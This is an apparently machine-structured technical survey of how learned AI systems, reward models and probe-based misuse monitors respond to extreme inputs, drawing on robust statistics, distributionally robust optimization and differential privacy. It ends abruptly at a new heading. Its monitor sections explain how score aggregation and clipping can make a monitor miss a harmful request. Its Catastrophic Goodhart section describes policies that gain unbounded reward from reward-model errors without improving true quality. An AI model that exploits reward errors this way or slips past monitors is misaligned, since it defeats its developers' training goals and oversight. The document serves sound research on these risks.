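# Sensitivity of Learned AI Systems and Monitors to Anomalous Inputs

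## What it means to limit the influence of one input

An anomalous input is an input, score or reward far outside the range that a system normally handles. Such values arise during training, when another model grades a system's answers, and when a monitor checks the system in use. A monitor tracks a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags what looks dangerous. Engineers have several standard ways to keep one extreme value from determining the result. Most closely resemble methods from robust statistics, the study of how statistical methods behave when data depart from their assumptions.

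Extreme values can have very different causes, and the size of a value alone does not show which cause is responsible. If it comes from a broken sensor, a scoring model's mistake or an attack, it makes sense to discount it. But it may also be the event the system exists to catch. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, gives an example from surveying in which a reference point suddenly appears in a new position, either because of a measuring blunder or because the ground has moved. Telling these apart takes redundant measurements or experience. Hampel estimates that gross errors make up 1 to 10 percent of routine scientific data, so some protection against them is worthwhile, but also holds that analysts should in principle set outliers aside for separate treatment and not simply reject them.

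### Where one input can do harm

A single extreme input can do damage in a training update, in a reward, or in a monitor's verdict.

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the correction. An odd batch can produce a very large gradient. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, the step is so large that the error grows to infinity and the run crashes. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself. For a gradient g, clipping limits the length ‖g‖. If ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold c, the program multiplies g by c/‖g‖, which reduces the length to c and keeps the direction.

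Clipping is rare in a healthy training run. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of one language model's training, reports clipping on 0.16% of steps after the run had settled. These steps were always isolated, and the run recovered immediately. That pattern fits occasional unusual batches of data better than it fits an unstable run.

How much protection clipping gives depends on what the program clips. If it clips the gradient of a whole batch, one extreme example can still determine the direction of that step, though clipping limits its length. Clipping smaller portions separately gives a stronger guarantee. *EasyPPO* (2026) analyses an average of M mini-batch gradients, each clipped to length c. Replacing one sampled answer's gradient with any other vector changes only one term of the average, so the average moves by at most 2c/M. This limit on the effect of any one input is called bounded influence.

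The second point of entry is the reward. Many language models learn partly from a reward model, a learned model that scores outputs to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

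The sigmoid in this recipe acts on the difference between two scores while the reward model is learning, and it puts no upper limit on the scores themselves. For the last stage, Lambert writes the change in the parameters as proportional to Ψ · ∇log π(a|s), where ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes answer a to prompt s more likely and Ψ measures how good the answer was. In the simplest version, Ψ is the score itself, so if the reward model gives 500 where 5 was right, the push toward that answer is a hundred times too strong. Most current methods instead set Ψ to the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than a baseline, but a wrong score can still have too much influence, as an example below shows.

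A monitor's output is also calculated from scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the monitors that Google now runs on its Gemini models. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a vector of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe, a small classifier trained on those activations, usually turns each vector into one score per token. An aggregation rule, such as the mean, the maximum or the highest moving average, combines the token scores into a single number. If that number exceeds a threshold, the system flags the prompt, and the operator can block the answer or send the case to a more careful check. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

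### Measuring influence

Statisticians have two main measures of how far bad data can move an estimate. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes when one adds a tiny share of data at one chosen value. Write F for the distribution of the data, T(F) for the estimate computed from it, and Δₓ for a distribution with all its mass at the value x. Then

IF(x; T, F) = lim_{ε→0} [T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F)] / ε

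The mixture in the numerator is a special case of Peter Huber's model of contaminated data. Rousseeuw (2019) works out the formula for the mean in *Robust Statistics*. If the mean of F is μ, the mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ leaves ε(x − μ), and dividing by ε leaves x − μ. This grows without limit as x grows, so the mean has unbounded influence. For the median, the middle value of the sorted data, the influence function depends only on which side of the middle x falls. On standard normal data, its magnitude is about 1.25 whether x is 1 or 500, while the influence function of the mean equals x.

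The breakdown point is the largest share of arbitrary bad data that an estimate tolerates before that data can move it arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, since one bad value is enough, and one half for the median. The *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) repeats Huber's comparison with a bridge, in which the influence function describes the effect of a very small disturbance and the breakdown point describes how large a disturbance the bridge can take before it falls. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so anyone who calls a method "robust" needs to specify which one they mean.

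### Five numbers

The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and a median of 3. Replacing the 5 with 500 raises the mean to 102, far from any of the five values, but leaves the median at 3. Clipping every value at 10 before averaging gives (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10)/5 = 4.

Trimming drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest, here 2, 3 and 4, for a result of 3. The winsorized mean instead replaces the extreme values with the nearest remaining ones before averaging. This is equivalent to clipping with limits taken from the data, whereas ordinary clipping uses a limit chosen beforehand.

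A squashing function is a smooth increasing function that compresses large values. Some squashing functions have a ceiling. For example, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which runs from −1 to 1, both stay below 1. The logarithm compresses strongly but has no ceiling, so a large enough input can push it past any level. Only a function with a ceiling bounds the influence of arbitrarily large values. The table shows how each summary changes as the fifth value grows while the other four stay at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

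| Summary of the five values | Fifth value 5 | 11 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 4.2 | 102 | 1,002 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean after clipping at 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean after trimming one value at each end | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean after squashing with 10·tanh(x/10) | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Mean of logarithms, converted back | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 10.4 |

The same table shows the drawback of each method. Clipping at 10 turns both 11 and 500 into 10. If 11 is a slightly high reading and 500 is a fire, no later step that receives only clipped values can tell them apart. The tanh version keeps some distance between 11 and 500 but almost none between 500 and 5,000. The logarithm keeps the order visible throughout, but the extreme value still moves the result.

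Discarding information in this way is optional, though, and robust summaries can also make an outlier easier to find. Rousseeuw gives the logarithms of ten people's annual incomes. Nine correspond to roughly $14,000 to $35,000, and the tenth to about $4 million. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The rule misses the tenth person, who is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, because that one income has inflated the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68. Statisticians call this masking. If distance is instead measured from the median, in units of a spread based on the middle half of the data, the same income is 31 units away. The outlier is visible this time because it could not distort the baseline, and because its original, unclipped value was available to compare with that baseline.

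A limit on one quantity can also leave another unprotected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is each answer's advantage. With rewards of 1 to 5, the answer that scored 1 gets an advantage of −1.41 and the answer that scored 4 gets +0.71. If an error changes the 5 to 500, these become −0.51 and −0.49, so training discourages a good answer almost as strongly as the worst one. The answer with the faulty reward gets an advantage of only 2.0. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1). But the differences among the other answers' advantages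 still shrink toward zero as the faulty reward grows.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) uses the median as the baseline for small groups, which removes the shift in the center. The differences between rewards still shrink if the denominator is an ordinary spread, because the outlier increases that too. Li and colleagues therefore replace each reward's distance u from a robust center with u/√(1 + (u/κ)²), which cannot exceed κ, before computing the spread. In the five-number case, with the median as center and κ = 10, the gap between the answers that scored 1 and 4 is 0.64 with the faulty reward, compared with 0.015 without this limit and 2.12 with clean rewards.

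### Two ways for a monitor to be wrong

Suppose the token scores for one prompt are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, and the monitor flags any prompt whose combined score exceeds 8. The monitor flags this prompt if it uses the plain mean, 102, but not if it uses the median, 3, or the mean after clipping, 4. The plain mean causes a false alarm if the 500 was a glitch in the probe, while clipping causes a miss if the 500 marked the only place in the prompt where a harmful request was detectable.

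Clipping does not always have this effect. The highest clipped score here is 10, which still exceeds the threshold of 8. If an alarm depends only on the highest score, a limit above the alarm threshold cannot prevent it, although clipping does remove information about how far the original score exceeded the threshold. The danger comes mainly from clipping scores before averaging them.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. For a fixed set of scores, lowering the threshold to reduce the false-negative rate raises the false-positive rate or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Interpreting either rate requires knowing what counts as a case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that an AI agent may give its monitor many chances to raise an alarm during one task.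 With a 5% false-positive rate at each of ten independent chances, about 40% of harmless tasks set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Low rates are also hard to establish. By Gao's calculation, certifying with 95% confidence that any threshold has a false-positive rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. Measuring the false-negative rate takes harmful cases, which are scarce for rare dangers.

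Several kinds of evidence bear on this trade-off. A theorem holds for every input that satisfies its assumptions, but cannot establish that real data satisfy them. Training experiments can isolate the effect of a limit by comparing runs with and without it, but usually for only a few models and tasks. Tests of trained networks show how existing systems respond to unusual inputs, but only the inputs that testers thought to try. Benchmarks measure false positive and false negative rates on labelled cases, which may not resemble live traffic. Observing monitors in use provides data on real traffic, but seldom a full count of what the monitors missed. Accident reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often to expect it.

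## What theory says about outliers and rare cases

Most theorems about outliers rest on Huber's model of contaminated data, which he introduced in 1964 in a paper reprinted as Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. Suppose that most observations come from a distribution F, the one the analyst wants to learn about, and that a share ε comes from some other distribution G. The data as a whole then follow

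P = (1 − ε)F + εG

The share ε is the contamination. The analyst assumes an upper limit for ε and a shape for F, usually the normal bell curve, but little or nothing about G. G might describe a broken sensor, a forger, or a small group of unusual but real cases, and the formula does not distinguish these. Some newer theorems allow a stronger adversary, who inspects the finished sample and then chooses which share ε of it to replace. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews both versions.

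Suppose a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution G, and the rest from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean of the mixture is ε times the mean of G, which can be any number. The median moves furthest when all of G lies on one side, and even then it moves by only Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. That is 0.066 for 5% contamination and 0.14 for 10%. The *Short course on robust statistics* includes a proof that no estimator can guarantee a smaller worst-case shift, provided that adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. Collecting more data does not remove the shift. With 10,000 observations, the median's random error is about 0.013, a fifth of the shift that 5% contamination can cause.

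### How a score function limits influence

Huber's estimators belong to a family called M-estimators. The analyst picks a loss function ρ and takes as the estimate the value t that minimizes the sum of ρ(xᵢ − t) over the observations. If ψ is the derivative of ρ, the minimum satisfies

ψ(x₁ − t) + ψ(x₂ − t) + … + ψ(xₙ − t) = 0

The function ψ is called the score function. One can think of each observation as pulling on the estimate with a force that ψ determines from its distance, with the estimate settling where the pulls cancel. Squared loss gives ψ(u) = u, so the pull grows with distance and the estimate is the mean. Absolute loss gives a pull of +1 or −1 regardless of distance, and the estimate is the median. Huber's score, which lies between these two, equals u up to a limit k and stays at k or −k beyond it, so it clips each observation's distance from the estimate.

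The influence function follows in a few lines. For a distribution F, the estimate T solves E[ψ(X − T)] = 0, where E is the average over F. Add a share ε of data at the value x, and the new estimate T_ε solves

(1 − ε)·E[ψ(X − T_ε)] + ε·ψ(x − T_ε) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The derivative of the factor (1 − ε) multiplies E[ψ(X − T)], which is zero. What remains is −E[ψ′(X − T)]·IF(x) + ψ(x − T) = 0, so

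IF(x) = ψ(x − T) / E[ψ′(X − T)]

The denominator does not depend on x, so the influence function is the score function multiplied by a constant. An M-estimator therefore has bounded influence exactly when its score function is bounded.

For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, Huber's estimate with k = 3 is 3.25. The four small values contribute a total of 10 − 4t and the large one contributes 3, and the estimate is the t that makes these sum to zero. With k = 10 the estimate is 5. Changing the 500 to 5,000 alters neither result.

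### Huber's 1964 result and the price on clean data

Huber wanted the estimator with the smallest variance under the worst contamination. In large samples from a symmetric distribution, the variance of an M-estimator with score ψ is approximately E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])² divided by the number of observations. For the mean, with F standard normal, that ratio equals (1 − ε) plus ε times the average of x² under G, so it has no upper limit. Capping the score at ±k limits the ratio, which is then largest when G puts all its mass beyond ±k, where ψ² is at its maximum of k² and ψ′ is zero.

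For normal F and symmetric G, the best choice is Huber's clipped score, with k chosen to solve

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ is the standard normal density. The proof treats the problem as a game between the statistician and an opponent who picks G. The opponent's best move produces a distribution that is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for that distribution, so no competitor can have a lower variance there. Huber's estimator also does no worse on any other distribution the opponent could have picked. Any rival must therefore have a worst case at least as bad.

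The formulas above give the following values, where 1 is the variance of the mean on clean data.

| Assumed contamination | Best k | Huber, clean data | Huber, worst case | Median, clean data | Median, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.57 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.94 |

The figure of 1.57 for the median is π/2. The median's variance is 1/(4f(0)²), where f(0) is the density at the center, and f(0) = 1/√(2π) for normal data. The median therefore needs 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision on clean normal data. Huber's estimator needs far fewer extra observations. *Robust Estimation*, a textbook chapter from TU Berlin, gives k = 1.345 as the usual default, which keeps 95% of the mean's efficiency. Setting k = 1 keeps about 90% but protects better against outliers. These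 values apply only after dividing the data by a robust measure of spread, and the chapter recommends 1.4826 times the median distance from the center. An ordinary standard deviation would grow with the outliers and loosen the limit on their influence.

The theorem's weak point is its requirement that G be symmetric. A failing sensor or an attacker usually pushes the data in one direction, which shifts the estimate by an amount that collecting more data does not remove. The median is the best choice for limiting this shift, so which estimator is "most robust" depends on the kind of harm one is guarding against.

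### Scores that return to zero

Under Huber's score, an observation a million units away still contributes k. Redescending scores instead fall back to zero at large distances. The best known is Tukey's biweight, ψ(u) = u(1 − (u/c)²)² for distances up to c and zero beyond. On standardized data, c = 4.685 gives 95% efficiency, the same as Huber's score with its default k.

With c = 10, and without standardizing, the biweight estimate for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500 is 2.5, the mean of the first four values, so the 500 has no effect. But t = 500 also solves the equation, because the four small values are more than 10 away from it and have no pull. Starting the calculation at the mean, 102, also fails, because all five values are more than 10 away and every pull is zero. The usual remedy, which TU Berlin also recommends, is to compute Huber's estimate first and start the biweight from there.

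The biweight is clearly preferable if the extreme values are errors, but Huber's score has an advantage if they might be real. With Huber's score, ten extreme observations on one side have ten times the influence of one, so a growing cluster gradually shifts the estimate. A redescending estimate such as the biweight can stay the same while a distant cluster grows. An analyst can still find the cluster by checking which observations have zero weight.

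### Masking

Deleting outliers before using ordinary methods can fail because masking can keep the outliers from being detected. Masking hid a single extreme income in Rousseeuw's example, and it gets worse with several outliers, because they can hide one another even where each would be obvious alone.

Suppose that in a set of twenty readings, the ordinary ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If one reading is 20, it lies more than four standard deviations from the mean of the whole set, and a three-standard-deviation rule catches it. If two readings are 20, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to about 6. Both outliers are then just under three standard deviations from the mean, so the rule catches neither. Removing the most extreme value and repeating the test also fails, because the first test finds nothing to remove.

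The median-based distance that flagged the income also flags both readings. This is why the *Short course on robust statistics* warns that outliers may be hard to recognize without first having a fairly robust estimate. The distance doesn't explain the readings, however. They could be two faults that agree by coincidence or share a cause, or two real events that look alike.

### When a rare group looks like contamination

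Suppose that 97% of readings follow a normal distribution around 0 and 3% follow one around 8. In one case, the readings near 8 are sensor faults and the true mean is 0. In another, there are no faults, 3% of the population is different, and the true mean is 0.24. Both cases produce the same distribution P, so any given dataset is as likely in one as in the other. Any procedure that receives only the readings must therefore behave identically in both. A million more readings would give a more precise estimate of P but would not show which case holds.

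An analyst who allows for 5% contamination therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether this subgroup is real or contamination. The answer depends on the assumed value of ε. If the distant readings made up 8% of the data, the same analyst could conclude that at least some of them were real.

The ambiguity also exists when no separate cluster is visible. If two normal distributions have centers roughly ε apart, adding contamination to each can make them identical. An estimator given only the resulting distribution must miss one of the original centers by about ε/2.

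*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai et al., 2024) studies how well a method can estimate the mean of every real group in data that also contains a share ε of arbitrary outliers. When ε is at least as large as the smallest group's share, the outliers can form a cluster that looks just like that group. Suppose two real groups make up 90% and 2% of the data and outliers make up the other 8%. An adversary can arrange the outliers as four copies of the 2% group in different places, and nobody can tell which of the five small clusters is real. A method that must not miss the real one has to report at least six candidate means. In general, with g groups whose smallest share is w, the list needs at least g + ε/w entries.

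Their algorithm comes close to that length when the groups are well separated, and needs to know only a lower limit on group size. So one theoretical alternative to discarding small clusters is to report them all and check each one by other means. This makes the list longer, and it grows quickly as the groups of interest become rarer. The impossibility theorem covers only the original data, not the information added by a second sensor, a repeated measurement or a person who investigates the case.

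### Learning rare cases by minimizing the largest loss

In supervised learning, each training example has a label with the right answer, and a loss measures how badly the model does on that example. Training usually minimizes the average loss. If 1% of examples belong to a rare kind, a model can get all of them wrong and still have an error rate of 1%.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, propose minimizing the largest loss on any training example rather than the average loss. Their motivating case is face detection. A system can learn from typical pictures that faces are oval and have eyes, a nose and a mouth. But a rule that checks only for an oval and eyes also does well on nearly all typical pictures, so they can't establish whether a watermelon with two eye-like marks is a face. A few unusual pictures can, but only if training requires the system to classify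 them correctly.

Their theorem describes when a few are enough. Let typical examples come from a distribution D₁ and rare ones from D₂, with rare examples making up a share r of the training data. The aim is an error of at most α on each distribution separately. Write H for the set of rules the learner can choose from, and H₁ for those rules in H that already have error at most α on typical cases. The VC dimension of a set of rules, written VC, is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way, and it measures how much data one needs to choose among the rules. Finally, let c be a gap, such that every rule in H₁ has an error on rare cases either of at most α or above c. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule that makes no mistakes on the training set meets the aim on both distributions if the number of examples is at least of the order of

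[VC(H)·log(1/α) + log(1/δ)]/α + [VC(H₁)·log(1/c) + log(1/δ)]/(c·r)

The proof has three steps:

- A sample this large very probably contains close to the expected number of examples of each kind, and at least half of it.
- The typical examples eliminate every rule with an error above α on typical cases. Any rule that fits them all is in H₁, and this accounts for the left-hand term.
- The rare examples then only have to choose within H₁. A rule in H₁ that fits them all very probably has an error of at most c on rare cases, and because of the gap its error must then be at most α.

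The reduction in examples needed can be large. In the face example, H₁ might contain the rules that require some subset of four features, such as eyes and a nose. If each missing feature accounts for at least an eighth of the rare cases, every wrong rule has an error of at least 1/8 on them, so c is 1/8. Suppose also that VC(H) is 1,000 and α and r are both 1%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning the rare cases from scratch would require about 1,000/(0.01 × 0.01), or ten million examples, while the theorem's two terms come to about 100,000 and 3,200.

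These savings depend on the gap, which real problems may not have, and on the existence of a rule that makes no mistakes. One outlier can violate the second condition. If two identical pictures have opposite labels, every rule gets one of them wrong. The largest loss is then the same for an excellent rule and a useless one, so minimizing it doesn't help choose between them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler offer two remedies. One is to train on a random subsample small enough to contain no outliers but large enough to contain rare examples. If there are q outliers, they suggest keeping a fraction 1/(100q) of the data. The chance of failure is then at most 3% if the original data contain at least 1,000·ln(100)·q rare examples, or roughly 4,600 for every outlier. This condition is sufficient, and a smaller ratio may work in practice. The other remedy lets the learner exempt up to K examples from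 the maximum. If K is as large as the number of rare examples, the learner may exempt exactly those. Both remedies require fewer outliers than rare examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler state that otherwise one cannot hope to benefit from the rare ones. The earlier limit also applies here, even though the examples have labels, because the labels may be wrong.

Their experiment supports the claim about learning rare cases but does not test the remedies. They trained a small image network to recognize faces, using either examples drawn evenly or a sampler that increasingly favored examples with high loss. The network reached zero training error after 30 passes through the data with the focused sampler, but still had 0.13% training error after 14,000 passes with even sampling. On new images, the error rate was 0.14% with the focused sampler and 0.35% with even sampling. Before the comparison,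 however, the researchers had removed every image that an earlier network misclassified, to ensure that a perfect rule existed. This would have removed many mislabelled images and probably some of the hardest correctly labelled ones.

### Giving hard cases more weight or less

Minimizing the largest loss is an extreme form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within some set around the training data. Robust statistics often does the reverse and uses the most favorable distribution in the set. For example, if five training examples have losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, dropping any one of them gives five possible reweighted datasets. A pessimist who fears that future data will be harder drops the 1, for an average loss of 127.25, while an optimist who thinks the data contain an error drops the 500, for an average of 2.5.

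In symbols, for a model with parameters θ and loss ℓ, DRO solves

minimize over θ the maximum over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ, X)]

where Q ranges over distributions near the data. Blanchet and colleagues show that robust statistics can be written with a second minimum in place of the maximum. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) likewise reports that choosing the most favorable distribution recovers many estimators from robust statistics.

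*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) describes robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) as games against an adversary, and the timing of the adversary's move justifies each approach. In robust statistics, the adversary corrupts the data before the statistician acts, so the statistician tries to undo the damage. In DRO, after the model is fixed, the adversary changes the conditions it faces, so the designer prepares for the worst. A system that faces both dangers cannot rely on one approach alone, because discounting the hardest examples may leave it unprepared for a rare case that becomes common, while emphasizing them means learning from corrupted data.

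Only some versions of DRO put extra weight on extreme examples. Versions that reweight the training data generally do, including those based on conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the highest losses. Other versions let the adversary move the data points but limit the average distance moved, called the Wasserstein-1 distance. For many linear models, this is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on large parameters, so no example gains weight.

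Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use that equivalence to combine the two kinds of protection. In their setting, an adversary sees a training sample from a clean distribution and replaces a share ε of it, and the test distribution may differ from the clean one by a Wasserstein-1 distance of up to ρ. Their algorithm first turns the worst-case problem into the penalized average. At each training step, it replaces the ordinary average over the data with a robust estimate of the mean wherever an outlier could distort the update to the model's parameters. For data with bounded covariance, they prove that the result's worst-case loss is within a constant times √ε of the best achievable, so reducing contamination from 4% to 1% halves the bound.

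Earlier methods handled the two dangers less cleanly. One prominent formulation becomes a variant of conditional value at risk when its allowance for distribution shift is reduced to zero, which makes it sensitive to training outliers. DORO, which minimizes a DRO loss after setting aside a share of the data, was tested in experiments but had no proof that its algorithm finds a good solution. In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) instead filter out poorly fitting observations during robust training.

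The guarantee from Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas is an advance, but it covers only models built on a linear function of the inputs, with convex losses that grow no faster than linearly, which excludes deep networks. It also concerns an average loss. If a rare group makes up less than ε of the clean data, the adversary can delete every example of it, and a model that fails on the whole group may still satisfy the bound.

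Huber's formula can also describe future cases rather than past ones. If a share ε of future cases may come from any distribution G, and losses have no upper limit, the worst-case average loss is infinite for every model, so it cannot guide a choice between them. For this setting, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops versions of contamination-based distributionally robust optimization (DRO) that remain well defined and tractable. The paper describes the trade-off between protection against such shifts and performance on the available data as a fundamental challenge.

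### The parallel in differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record is in the data. It requires a randomized procedure whose output probabilities barely change when one record changes. If x and x′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[output from x is in S] ≤ e^η · Pr[output from x′ is in S]

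where a smaller η means stronger privacy. This is stricter than bounded influence, which limits how far an estimate moves but not how recognizable the movement is.

Let S be the event "the procedure raises an alarm," and let x contain one alarming record that x′ lacks. If the procedure raises a false alarm on x′ 1% of the time and η is 1, it can raise an alarm on x at most 2.7% of the time, so it will miss the record at least 97% of the time. This limit follows from the definition, so it applies to every procedure that satisfies it. For a group of m such records, applying the inequality m times gives a factor of e^(mη), so a large enough group can be detectable even when a single record is not, as with contamination. With five records, the limit exceeds 100%, and the definition no longer rules out reliable detection at that false-alarm rate.

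The two fields have also arrived at nearly the same test. To decide between two hypotheses, a statistician normally adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each observation favors one hypothesis over the other. According to the *Short course on robust statistics*, Huber and Strassen showed in 1973 that the best test under slight contamination clips each ratio. In 2019, without drawing on that work, privacy researchers found that clipping the logarithms and adding random noise gives a nearly optimal private test. Suppose log ratios are clipped to between −2 and 2. An observation with a log ratio of 50 in favor of danger then counts as 2, and thirty mildly reassuring observations at −0.1 each bring the total to −1, compared with 47 without clipping.

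Researchers who want both privacy and outlier detection have had to compromise on one or the other. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls the two tasks "intrinsically conflicting" and mainly reports aggregates, such as how many outliers fall in a given region, so that analysts can notice an abnormal situation without identifying anyone. *PCOR* (2021) uses a relaxed definition of privacy to explain in what context a particular record is an outlier. *DPOAD* (2022) keeps protection for normal records and lowers it for anomalies.

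## What theory says about extreme errors in a reward

A reward model's score is an estimate of what its developers want. Write V for the true value of an answer, which nobody observes directly, and X for the reward model's error. Training then uses the score

U = V + X

Anything that raises X raises U as much as a real improvement would. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

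The usual safeguard is to keep the trained model close to its starting point, on the assumption that the reward model's errors are small there. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, which for a language model means a probability distribution over answers. If the starting policy gives answer x the probability Q(x) and the trained policy gives it P(x), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

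KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is zero if the policies P and Q are identical, and it grows as P puts more probability on answers that were rare under Q. Training maximizes the average of U minus β · KL(P‖Q), where β sets how heavily divergence is penalized.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average U with almost no KL divergence, while the average V stays at its starting level.

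### How a policy can earn unlimited reward cheaply

The distribution of a random variable U is heavy-tailed if Pr(U > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, so that e^(sx) · Pr(U > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The proof constructs a new policy from the starting one. Pick a number c and a threshold t larger than c. Multiply the probability of every answer that scores above t by one common factor, chosen so that these answers together have probability c/t. Scale all the other answers down by another common factor so that the total remains 1. Two things follow as t increases:

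- The average reward rises by at least c in the limit, because a share c/t of answers now scores more than t.
- The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/Pr(U > t)), where Pr is the probability under the starting policy. With a heavy tail, log(1/Pr(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression goes to zero.

Since c can be any number, the average reward can be arbitrarily high. The table compares two starting policies for c = 10. Rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³ under the first policy and e^(−t) under the second. The construction raises the average reward by about 15 in the first case and about 10 in the second.

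| Threshold t | Answers above t | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail | Largest rise in V at the power-law KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 10.00 | 0.024 |

The last column shows why V stays where it was. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, as the column assumes, no policy can raise its average by more than √(2·KL). Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the average of any light-tailed quantity returns to its starting value as the KL divergence goes to zero. In the bottom row, the policy gives its usual answers 99,999 times in 100,000 and otherwise gives an answer with an enormous, mistaken score.

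The result carries over to language models because a model builds its answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. For any distribution over finished answers, some rule for choosing each next token produces that distribution.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Training can only raise the probability of answers it samples, and in the bottom row the starting policy produces the relevant answers once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still improve V. A model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the theorem is still relevant if they resemble a heavy-tailed distribution up to very high scores.

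The problem also arises without KL. Kwa and colleagues consider selecting only answers with U above a threshold. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V of the selected answers returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, because a very high U then almost always comes from an extreme error and provides almost no information about V.

### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

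The result is much better when the errors are light-tailed, X and V are independent, and V has no upper limit. The average V under the best policy then grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If X and V are independent, the e^(X/β) factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so V rises as much as it would if V were the reward. For example, if both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of the apparent improvement is real and half is error.

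Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. In their example, V is standard normal, and the errors are normal with mean zero at every level of V. The reward model scores answers perfectly except when V is between −1 and 1, where it makes large errors. Nearly all extremely high scores then belong to middling answers that the model overrated. As the selection threshold rises, the average V of the selected answers approaches a limit no higher than 1.

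Other theoretical work also finds that the effect of optimization depends on more than the shape of the error's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that even light-tailed errors can then produce the strong version, and that lighter tails make it worse. Dependence could also explain why heavy optimization reduced true quality in earlier experiments at OpenAI. Kwa and colleagues favor this explanation because the open reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

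### Bounding each reward

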